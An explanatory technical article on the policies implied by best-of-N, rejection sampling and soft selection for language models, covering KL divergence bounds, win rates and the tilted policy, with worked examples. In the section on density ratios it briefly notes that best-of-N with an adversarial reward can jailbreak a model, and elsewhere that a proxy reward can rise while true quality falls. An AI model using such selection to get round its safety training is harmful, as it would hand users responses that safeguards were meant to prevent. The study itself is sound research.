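# The policies implied by best-of-N, rejection sampling and soft selection

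## What is a selection procedure, and what policy does it define?

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the response. The process is random, so the same prompt usually leads to a different response each time, and some are better than others. A selection procedure draws several responses from the model, scores them, and returns one according to a fixed rule. The best-known rule, best-of-N, returns the highest-scoring of N responses. Selection doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), but the returned responses follow a different probability distribution from the model's own. We can study that distribution much as we would study a newly trained model.

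### Prompts, policies and rewards

The prompt is $x$ and a whole response is $y$. A language model builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Researchers call this distribution over responses a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule for choosing actions. Here the prompt is the situation and the whole response is a single action. The reference policy, or base model, supplies the candidates. Often a company has already fine-tuned it on examples of good answers or on human ratings.

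A reward function $r(x,y)$ assigns a number to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The number may come from a test suite if the response is a program, or from a proof checker if it is a proof. For most other writing, it comes from a reward model, a second language model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual statistical assumption that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $y$ scores one point higher than $y'$, this probability is about 73%. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change the predictions.

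Selection uses a score called the proxy reward, which is meant to measure a quality called the true reward. The proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in which the proxy reward kept rising with N while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. In the definitions below, $r$ is whatever score the procedure uses.

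### Four procedures and the policies they imply

All four procedures start from the same two abilities, drawing a response from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and scoring it.

- Best-of-N: draw N responses independently, score them all, and return the one with the highest score.
- Rejection sampling: draw one response and accept it with a probability set by its score. If it fails, discard it and draw again, until one is accepted.
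- Threshold filtering: draw one response and return it if its score passes a fixed threshold. Otherwise discard it and draw again.
- Soft best-of-N: draw N responses independently, score them all, and return one at random, choosing each with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$.

Filtering is rejection sampling in which the acceptance probability is always 0 or 1. In soft selection, $\lambda$ is a temperature. When $\lambda$ is near zero, soft selection almost always chooses the top-scoring candidate, as best-of-N does. When $\lambda$ is very large, all N candidates are about equally likely to be chosen, so the result is approximately a draw from the reference policy.

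Each procedure's implied policy is the distribution of the response it returns, over all the randomness of drawing and choosing. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses a model with only three possible responses, labelled here A, B and C, with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which happens with probability $0.75^4 \approx 0.316$. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which happens with probability $1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.185$. Otherwise it returns B. Similar arithmetic gives the other rows below.

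| Procedure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.316 | 0.498 | 0.185 |
| Rejection sampling, acceptance probability equal to the score | 0.140 | 0.382 | 0.478 |
| Filter with threshold 0.1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Soft best-of-4, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.664 | 0.220 | 0.116 |

The filter removes A and leaves B and C in their original ratio of four to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes the same point with a dialogue system that must never curse. Discarding every response that contains a curse word leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

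Nobody could fill in such a table for a real model. A developer with access to the model can compute $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for a response by multiplying token probabilities. But the chance that best-of-N returns that response also depends on the total probability the model gives to all lower-scoring responses, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are $50{,}000^{100}$ responses of 100 tokens alone. Sampling from the implied policy doesn't require computing its probabilities, because running the procedure once gives an exact draw. Best-of-N has a short formula for these probabilities, but it contains a quantity that one can only estimate from samples.

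### Four measurements

The density ratio of a response is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. For best-of-4 in the table, the ratios are about 0.42 for A, 2.49 for B and 3.71 for C. Selection raises C's probability by the largest factor, although C is still less common than B.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, summarizes these ratios in one number. It is the average of their logarithms, with the average taken under the new policy $\pi$:

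$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. For best-of-4, the three responses contribute $-0.27$, $0.45$ and $0.24$, for a total of 0.42 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, and it is not symmetric. For instance, the filter's divergence from the reference policy is finite, but the reference policy's divergence from the filter is infinite because the filter gives A zero probability.

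The win rate is the probability that a response from one policy scores higher than an independent response from another, with ties counted as half. If best-of-4 returns C, it beats a fresh reference draw with probability 0.95 and ties with probability 0.05, for a value of 0.975. The corresponding values are 0.85 for B and 0.375 for A. Weighting these values by how often best-of-4 returns each response gives a win rate of about 0.72 against the reference policy. Any policy has a win rate of exactly 0.5 against itself. In many of the experiments, people compare the responses, and the win rate is based on which response they prefer instead of which scores higher.

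The reward quantile $u$ of a response is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than it does. Here A has quantile 0.75, B has 0.95 and C has 1. Quantiles preserve the order of the scores but not their size. Best-of-N depends only on the order, so replacing scores with quantiles loses nothing it uses. For example, if C's score fell from 0.820 to 0.165, the best-of-4 row of the table would stay the same, but the soft best-of-4 row would change.

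### The objective behind human-feedback training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model against a reward model, does change the weights. Its aim is high reward without too much drift from the starting point, and the usual objective expresses this as a trade:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

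The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence. Korbak and colleagues point out that when $\beta$ is zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response (or spreads it over several that tie). They call this distribution collapse, and they stress that even a perfect reward function would not prevent it. Collapse would remove the variety in the model's answers, along with the information their spread carries about the model's uncertainty.

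With a positive $\beta$ the objective has exactly one solution, the tilted policy:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. In the three-response example, $\beta = 0.5$ gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.591, 0.212 and 0.197. Best-of-4 gives C nearly the same probability but shifts far more probability from A to B, because it uses only rank and B ranks well above A. B's score is only slightly higher than A's, so the tilt barely raises B's probability relative to A's.

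The tilted policy is the ideal target of human-feedback training with a KL penalty. Training only approaches it, because the optimizer is imperfect and there may be no weights that reproduce it exactly. Sampling from it directly is also hard, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. One way to approximate it is soft best-of-N, whose implied policy converges to the tilted policy as N grows if $\lambda = \beta$. The formula for the tilted policy also applies when $y$ is a sequence of actions, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses it this way for agents built on models whose weights can't be accessed.

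### From summaries to agents

Early work used best-of-N partly for measurement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, mainly by reinforcement learning. To compare scoring rules, they drew up to 2,048 summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, kept the one that each rule ranked first, and had people judge the winners. As N grew, selecting by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, stopped improving quality sooner and at a lower level than selecting by their reward models. They considered best-of-N an inefficient optimizer, but liked that it was simple and unaffected by the scale of the scores.

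A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) made best-of-N part of the system itself. It fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references, then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one that a reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same 175-billion-parameter model 68% of the time. Answers from reinforcement learning against the same reward model were preferred 58% of the time. The number of samples that made efficient use of computing power when answering depended on the model's size. It was 4 for a 760-million-parameter model, 16 for a 13-billion one and 64 for the largest.

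Meta then used selection to produce training data. For *Llama 2* (2023), it drew K answers per prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers, which moves the model towards the implied policy. It used only this method in the early rounds of human-feedback training and added reinforcement learning later. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates, and the smaller models were trained on its selected answers. For Llama 3, Meta typically drew 10 to 30 candidates per prompt (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). WebGPT and both Llama reports call this procedure "rejection sampling", but it is best-of-N. In statistics, the name refers only to the accept-or-discard procedure defined above.

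Selection still supplies training data. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes pipelines for reasoning models in which a model that has finished reinforcement learning generates many answers, and a filter selects the good ones to add to a fine-tuning set of around 800,000 examples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports that best-of-N and similar methods are widely used throughout the post-training of frontier models.

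The other main use is at inference time, especially in mathematics and programming. AlphaCode, an early example described in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), generated a very large number of programs, filtered them by how they behaved when run, and clustered the rest into a small set of submissions. According to the survey, more draws make it more likely that a correct answer is among the candidates, but the scoring rule still has to pick it out. The gain from selection also varies by model. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, used four statistics of models' sampled answers to rank the models by their gain from best-of-N, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between predicted and measured gains. Each extra draw takes computation and adds less than the one before, so *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*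 (2026) treats the choice of N as a trade-off between reward and computation.

By late 2026 researchers were also applying best-of-N within long tasks. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), one model proposes several actions at each turn, and a separate model chooses among them without simulating their outcomes.

### What a small KL divergence buys

Most of the theory measures a selection procedure by how much reward it gains for a given KL divergence from the reference policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the common reason for wanting a small divergence, which is that a policy close to the reference policy largely keeps its capabilities, including the many that the reward does not measure. Stiennon and colleagues penalized KL divergence in training for two more specific reasons. The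 penalty kept the model from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it kept the summaries similar to those they had trained the reward model on, where its scores were most trustworthy.

But the divergence is an average of log ratios, so it doesn't depend on what the responses say, and it can be small even when a rare response becomes much more likely. Suppose a model begins half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", whatever the rest of the answer says. A policy that always begins with "Sure" and changes nothing else is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats away, farther than best-of-4 in the three-response example. Now suppose that a harmful response has probability one in a million, and that a new policy returns it one time in a hundred and otherwise draws from the reference policy. The divergence is only about 0.08 nats, though the density ratio of the harmful response is 10,000.

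A better trade-off between reward and divergence also doesn't guarantee better answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, in reinforcement learning, an explicit KL penalty increased proxy reward at the same divergence but didn't increase true reward. Divergence is best read as a limit on how much a policy can change, and a change within that limit can make its answers better or worse.

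### A running example with four draws

A model that writes paragraphs almost never produces the same response twice, so an example with only three responses doesn't resemble it well. A more useful idealization is a model whose responses all have different scores, with no single response having a noticeable share of the probability. Reward quantiles are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so 30% of the model's responses have a quantile of 0.3 or less, 80% have a quantile of 0.8 or less, and so on. We can lay all the responses along a line of length one, from worst to best, with each taking up a stretch as wide as its probability. Drawing a response is then the same as picking a random point on the line. Beirami and colleagues use a picture of this kind in their derivation.

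Suppose four draws have quantiles 0.31, 0.87, 0.52 and 0.08. Best-of-4 returns the second response, whatever the underlying scores. A filter that accepts only the top quarter of responses rejects the first draw and stops at the second. Rejection sampling with an acceptance probability equal to the quantile stops at the first draw with probability 0.31. Soft best-of-4 depends on the scores themselves. If they equal the quantiles and $\lambda$ is 0.25, it returns the second response about 72% of the time.

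## What does best-of-N sample from, and how far is it from the base model?

Best-of-N draws N random responses from the base model and keeps the best one. If the base model's responses are ordered from worst to best, the position of the kept response has a simple distribution, and nearly everything known about best-of-N's distance from the base model is derived from that distribution.

### The largest of N random points

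The largest of N points lies at or below $u$ only if all N of them do. Each does so with probability $u$, and the draws are independent, so the probability is $u^N$. Differentiating gives the density of the returned response's quantile:

$$f_N(u) = N u^{N-1}, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1.$$

With N = 1 the density is flat, because best-of-1 is the reference policy. The reference policy's density on this line is 1 everywhere, so $Nu^{N-1}$ is also the density ratio. The four draws in the running example had quantiles 0.31, 0.87, 0.52 and 0.08, and best-of-4 multiplies the probability of responses at those quantiles by 0.12, 2.63, 0.56 and 0.002. It makes responses above a quantile of about 0.63 more likely than under the reference policy and responses below it less likely.

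A real response has some positive probability, so it occupies a short stretch of the line instead of a single point. Let $F(y)$ be the reward quantile of $y$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score strictly lower. The stretch for $y$ runs from $F^-(y)$ to $F(y)$, and best-of-N returns $y$ when the largest point lands there:

$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

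Beirami and colleagues prove this for a model with finitely many possible responses and no tied scores. For response B in the three-response example, the formula gives $0.95^4 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.498$, which matches the earlier table. If several responses share a score and the procedure picks at random among tied draws, the group occupies one stretch, and its members keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy.

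When scores are continuous, the density $Nu^{N-1}$ equals $N e^{(N-1)\log u}$, so best-of-N is exactly a tilted policy with reward $\log u$ and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that the two policies coincide in this case only when the reward is the logarithm of the quantile, up to shifting and rescaling. On a logarithmic scale, the step from the 1st percentile to the 2nd counts as much as the step from the 50th to the 100th. So best-of-N makes the worst responses much less likely but distinguishes much less among the good ones.

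The continuous line is a good approximation of a model with many rare responses. When Balasundaram and Rameshwar replace it with $d$ equally likely responses and keep the logarithmic reward, the divergence of best-of-N from the tilted policy is approximately $N/(8(N-2)d^2)$. For $N = 10$ and only 100 responses, that is less than 0.00002 nats.

### No response becomes more than N times as likely

Best-of-N can return a response only if it has drawn it. If the reference policy gives the response probability $p$, then at least one of N draws produces it with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which is never more than $Np$. Dividing by $p$ bounds the density ratio:

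$$\frac{\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p} \;\le\; N.$$

The top-scoring response comes close to the first of these limits, because best-of-N selects it whenever it is sampled. Response C's ratio under best-of-4 was 3.71, against a cap of 4.

Best-of-N would need more than 10,000 draws to raise the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to one in a hundred, as in an earlier example, even if the score ranked that response first. With 16 draws, the probability could reach at most 16 in a million.

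The same argument applies to any set of responses, including harmful ones. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful and the score favours them, best-of-16 can return one about 15% of the time. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-N with an adversarial reward is an effective way to jailbreak a model, that is, to get responses that its safety training was meant to prevent.

### The divergence formula

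If no density ratio exceeds N, then the KL divergence, an average of log ratios, can't exceed $\log N$. On the continuous line we can calculate it exactly. The log ratio at quantile $u$ is $\log N + (N-1)\log u$, and its average under the density $f_N$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 f_N(u)\,\log u\,du.$$

The function $u^N\log u - u^N/N$ has derivative $f_N(u)\log u$. It goes from 0 at $u=0$ to $-1/N$ at $u=1$, so the integral equals $-1/N$, and the divergence is

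$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

| N | $\log N$ | Divergence from the formula, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), a post on the mathematics of optimizing an imperfect score, compares best-of-N with sampling only from the top 1/N of the distribution. Sampling only from that top slice would multiply the probability of each response in it by N, giving a KL divergence from the reference policy of $\log N$. Best-of-N is less concentrated because, for large N, all N draws miss the top slice about 37% of the time, and it then returns a response from below the slice. Its divergence is therefore almost one nat lower.

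The length of the response doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. Choosing among 16 one-line answers and choosing among 16 ten-page reports both cost at most 1.84 nats, because a single choice is made over whole responses. (Choosing repeatedly, block by block within a response, is different: the bound then grows with the number of blocks.)

The formula also means that large divergences require very many draws. Once N is large, each extra nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach that divergence, and the post concludes that the method suits only small amounts of optimization.

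### From exact value to upper bound

The formula was in use well before anyone examined its assumptions in print. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues gave it in a footnote as a way to calculate the divergence analytically. They used it to compare best-of-N with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in their summarization work. At the same average reward, people judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality, but the PPO policy was farther from the starting model. OpenAI's post called the formula exact for distributions without point masses, those in which no single outcome has positive probability. No language model meets that condition, since each response it can produce has positive probability.

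Beirami and colleagues (ICML 2025) list six works from 2020 to 2024 that used the formula as the true divergence, then disprove the equality and show that the formula is an upper bound.

Their counterexample has only two responses, each with probability one half, and the score prefers one of them. Best-of-N returns the worse response only if all N draws produce it, which has probability $2^{-N}$. The divergence is therefore

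$$\log 2 - h(2^{-N}), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

At N = 4 the exact KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At N = 16 the two values are 0.693 and 1.84. The exact divergence can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, which is the divergence from the base model of a policy that always returns the better response, but the formula keeps growing with N.

The formula overshoots because the density $Nu^{N-1}$ rises from left to right within the stretch of the line that belongs to one response, and the integral counts this rise as a departure from the reference policy. But every point on the stretch stands for the same text, so only the average density over the stretch affects the policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the true divergence is exactly a sum with one term per response. Each term is the divergence between the rising density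 on that response's stretch and a flat one, weighted by the probability that best-of-N returns the response. No term can be negative, so the formula can't be too low.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof that needs weaker assumptions. The proof expresses the score of a random response as an increasing function of an exponential random variable, so the best-of-N score is the same function applied to the largest of N such variables. Applying one function to two random variables can't increase the divergence between them (the data processing inequality). The divergence is therefore at most that between the largest of N exponential variables and a single one, which is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

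Mroueh's argument allows tied scores and infinitely many responses, so it also covers continuous outputs, such as images from diffusion models. For equality, it requires that no two responses have the same score and that the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

Tied scores matter a great deal in programming, where the score is often just pass or fail. Suppose 30% of a model's programs pass the tests. Best-of-16 then returns a passing program 99.7% of the time, and its divergence from the base model is 1.18 nats instead of the 1.84 given by the formula. More draws can't raise the divergence above $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$ nats. This holds even if the model never writes the same program twice, because all passing programs get the same score. The two-outcome example is therefore a fair description of selection with a verifier that only accepts or rejects.

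The correction mostly strengthens the older comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found PPO farther from the starting model than best-of-N, and if the formula overstated the distance for best-of-N, the true difference was at least as large as they thought. Published plots of reward against divergence that used the formula place best-of-N at or to the right of its true position, so they can understate how well the method does.

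### How large can the gap be?

When all the scores are distinct, Beirami and colleagues bound the gap from above by

$$2N(N-1)\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^2.$$

The sum is the probability that two independent draws are identical. Since N draws contain $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs. If no response has probability above $\delta$, the bound is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, so the formula is accurate when $N^2\delta$ is small. At N = 16, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.01 nats only if the probability that two draws match is at most about one in 48,000. Most paragraph-length answers sampled at an ordinary temperature should easily meet this condition, but short factual answers won't.

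The guarantee is very loose. With 100 equally likely responses and N = 10, it allows a gap of 1.8 nats, more than the formula's total value of 1.40, while the actual gap is about 0.0004. In the numerical examples of Beirami and colleagues with $L$ equally likely responses, the formula works well when N is much smaller than $L$, and the true divergence levels off around N = $L$. A more useful rule of thumb uses N times the probability of the responses that selection returns. The formula is close when this product is well below 1 but may be badly wrong when it is well above 1.

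There is a lower bound on the gap as well, and it depends on the top-scoring response. Let $\varepsilon$ be that response's probability under the reference policy. As N grows, best-of-N returns it almost every time, and the divergence settles at $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The gap is at least

$$\left(1-e^{-N\varepsilon}\right)\log(N\varepsilon) - 1,$$

which increases without limit. In the two-outcome example at N = 64 it gives 2.47 nats, and the actual gap is 2.48.

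As N grows, a single prompt can pass through two regimes. At first, nearly all the draws are different, and each increase in N moves the policy further from the base model. Later, the best response has usually been drawn already, so extra draws barely change the policy, even though the divergence calculated from the formula keeps rising steadily.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact divergence depends on $F$ and $F^-$ for every response, which are infeasible to compute for a real model. But the reference probability $\varepsilon_N$ of the response that best-of-N returned is easy to compute, and Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses only $\varepsilon_N$ and $N$.

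They start from the cap on the density ratio, which suggests the estimate $\log\big((1-(1-\varepsilon_N)^N)/\varepsilon_N\big)$. Its average is never below the true divergence, and it levels off where it should. When every response is rare, though, it is too high by $(N-1)/N$, almost a full nat. To remove this excess, they treat the returned response as if it occupied the top stretch of the line, and treat everything below it as continuous:

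$$d_N(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^N\left(\log N + (N-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{N-1}{N}\right) + \left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\varepsilon}.$$

The first term is the integral over the continuous part, and the second is the contribution of the single top response. For very small $\varepsilon$, the expression reduces to the old formula. In the two-outcome example at N = 4, it gives 0.50 and the old formula gives 0.64, while the true value is 0.46.

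If $\varepsilon$ is the probability of the top-scoring response, $d_N(\varepsilon)$ is provably an upper bound on the divergence. But nobody can be sure of having seen the top-scoring response, so the estimator uses the returned response's probability instead, and the proof no longer applies. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator is still an upper bound on average. Tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical experiments were consistent with this, but it was still a conjecture in the 2025 version, and no proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since. Beirami and colleagues do prove that every value of the estimator lies between zero and the old formula, so replacing the formula with the estimator can't make a reported divergence larger.

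Some of the tests use deliberately awkward distributions. In one, the best of five responses has probability 0.0001, and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence rises quickly to about $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, as the best of the four common responses comes to be selected almost every time. It stays near that level until the rare response starts to turn up regularly, around N = 10,000, and then climbs towards 9.21. At N = 1,000 the true value is 1.82 nats, while the old formula gives 5.91. Another test has 200 responses, of which the top three have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1, and its curve rises in several such steps.

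The estimator tracks these curves well on average, but single runs can vary a lot. In the five-response case at N = 1,000, about nine runs in ten return a common response, and the estimator gives 1.39. The rest return the rare response, and it gives 5.91. The mean is 1.82, which is almost exactly right, but someone who made only a few runs would probably report 1.39 and not know they had missed the rare response. Each run needs N draws, so averaging over many runs takes a lot of sampling.

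Beirami and colleagues also tried the estimator on a real model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They gave it prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and scored responses first by likelihood under the model and then by brevity. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the old formula was already loose at around N = 20, and the estimator was much closer to a separate upper bound calculated from 100 samples. They picked the four prompts by hand, so the results don't show how common the effect is.

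### Other distances

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio between best-of-N and the base model. Averaging other functions of that ratio gives a different impression of how far best-of-N moves. Mroueh's argument applies to a family of such distances. Each has a simple formula in the continuous case, and that formula becomes an upper bound when individual responses have positive probability or scores are tied.

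| N | Total variation | Mean squared density ratio | KL divergence of the reference policy from best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 2.29 | 1.61 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 8.26 | 12.2 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 32.3 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 500 | 992 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one set of responses. For N = 4, the difference is largest for the set of responses above the break-even quantile of 0.63. Responses from the reference policy fall in this set 37% of the time, and responses from best-of-4 fall in it 84% of the time. Most of the increase in total variation comes at small N, and going from 64 draws to 1,000 adds very little.

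The last column gives the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses. It equals $N-1-\log N$, which grows almost in proportion to N. It is large because best-of-N almost never returns the worst responses, which the reference policy still produces. Unlike a filter's reverse divergence, it remains finite, because best-of-N returns even the worst response if every draw produces it.

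The mean squared density ratio, with the average taken under the reference policy, is

$$\int_0^1 \left(Nu^{N-1}\right)^2 du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1},$$

or about N/2 for large N. (It is one more than the chi-squared divergence that Mroueh bounds.) This average has a practical meaning for anyone who wants to study best-of-N without running it over and over. One can draw a single pool of responses and give each a weight according to its rank, so that the weighted pool imitates best-of-N. OpenAI's post describes an estimator of this kind, which considers every possible subset of N responses from the pool at once. With the four running draws and N = 2, for instance, there are six pairs. The response at 0.87 wins three of them, the one at 0.52 wins two, and the one at 0.31 wins one, so their weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The same pool can then serve for every N up to its size.

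Reweighting loses information because a few responses carry most of the weight. The number of independent draws that a reweighted pool is equivalent to is approximately the pool size divided by the mean squared ratio. For N = 64, a pool of 1,000 responses is equivalent to about 1,000/32.3, or 31, independent draws from best-of-64. Splitting the same pool into separate groups of 64 would give only 15 draws.

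### The same N on different prompts

Researchers usually report one divergence, averaged over a set of prompts. The upper bound holds for each prompt, so it also holds for the average. But a fixed N can move the policy by very different amounts on different prompts, and the average doesn't show this.

Suppose half the prompts are factual questions on which the model already gives the top-scoring answer 90% of the time, and half are open-ended requests on which it never repeats itself. Best-of-16 moves the policy about 0.11 nats from the base model on the factual questions and 1.84 on the open-ended requests. The average is 0.97, which is far from both values, and the formula gives 1.84 for both groups.

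The divergence depends on which answer scores higher as well as on how varied the answers are, so low variety alone doesn't make it small. If the model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the correct one 10% of the time, and the correct one scores higher, the divergence is 1.42 nats at N = 16 and approaches $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ nats as N grows. Selection helps most on prompts like this, and averaging them with easy questions understates how far the policy moves on them.

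For a given N, best-of-N has the same upper limit on divergence from the base model for every prompt. Training against a reward usually limits or penalizes only the average divergence, so a trained policy can stay close to the base model on most prompts and move very far from it on a few. For example, a best-of-16 policy and a trained policy might both average 1.5 nats. The best-of-16 policy can't exceed 1.84 nats on any prompt, but the trained policy could reach 100 nats or more on one prompt in a hundred.

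## Does any policy gain more reward for the same KL divergence?

Best-of-16 moves the policy at most 1.84 nats from the base model. The tilted policy gains the most expected reward possible for a given KL divergence, and best-of-N equals it only when the scores follow one particular kind of distribution. For win rate, best-of-N is so close to the optimum at the same divergence that the difference hardly matters.

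### Why nothing beats the tilted policy

Take any policy $\pi$ and measure its divergence from the tilted policy $\pi_\beta$. Substituting the formula for $\pi_\beta$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_\beta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \log Z.$$

The same equation holds when $\pi$ is the tilted policy itself, and then the left side is zero. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $\log Z$:

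$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \beta\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_\beta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

If the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the reference policy is no larger than that of $\pi_\beta$, the last two terms sum to at least zero. The first term is also a divergence, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if $\pi = \pi_\beta$. The tilted policy therefore has a higher expected reward than any other policy with the same or smaller divergence from the reference.

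The identity also limits how far a nearly optimal policy can be from the tilted policy. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that a policy within the same divergence limit whose reward is $\varepsilon$ below the tilted policy's is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$ nats from it.

In the three-response example, the reference policy has an expected score of 0.086, and best-of-4 raises it to 0.239 at a KL divergence of 0.42 nats. The tilted policy with the same divergence has $\beta \approx 0.34$ and an expected score of 0.318, so best-of-4 achieves only about two thirds of the possible gain. The tilted policy returns C, the only response with a high score, 34% of the time. Best-of-4 can't return C that often, because it can at most quadruple C's original probability of 5%. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses this example, and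 in its plots best-of-N stays well below the best possible trade-off until N is about 50, though soft best-of-N can come close to it with fewer draws.

### Raw reward or win rate?

Best-of-4 is nearly optimal if we count wins instead of adding up scores. In the same example, at the same 0.42 nats, its win rate against the reference policy is 0.7229, and the highest any policy can reach is 0.7230. The two criteria give different results because C's score is far above B's, and the size of that gap doesn't affect the win rate.

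Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue for win rate when the reward comes only from people's choices between pairs of responses. These choices show which response is better but not by how much, so any increasing transformation of the reward fits them equally well. Such a transformation leaves win rate the same, but it changes expected reward and can change the policy that maximizes it.

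The usual preference model does fix the size of reward differences, by tying each difference to a probability of being preferred, but only if people's choices follow the assumed curve. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong measure for rewards with an absolute scale, such as money saved or tests passed, where a small win and a large win should count differently. The choice of measure also affects conclusions about best-of-N with an imperfect reward model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate and that some earlier alternatives are not.

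### The best win rate at each divergence

Best-of-N's win rate against the reference policy has a simple formula when no two responses tie. Draw N + 1 responses from the reference policy, give N of them to best-of-N, and keep the last as its opponent. Each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best of all, so best-of-N wins with probability

$$\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

Using the reward quantile gives the same answer. A response at quantile $u$ beats a random reference response with probability $u$, so a policy's win rate is its average quantile. For best-of-N, this is $\int_0^1 u \cdot N u^{N-1}\,du = N/(N+1)$.

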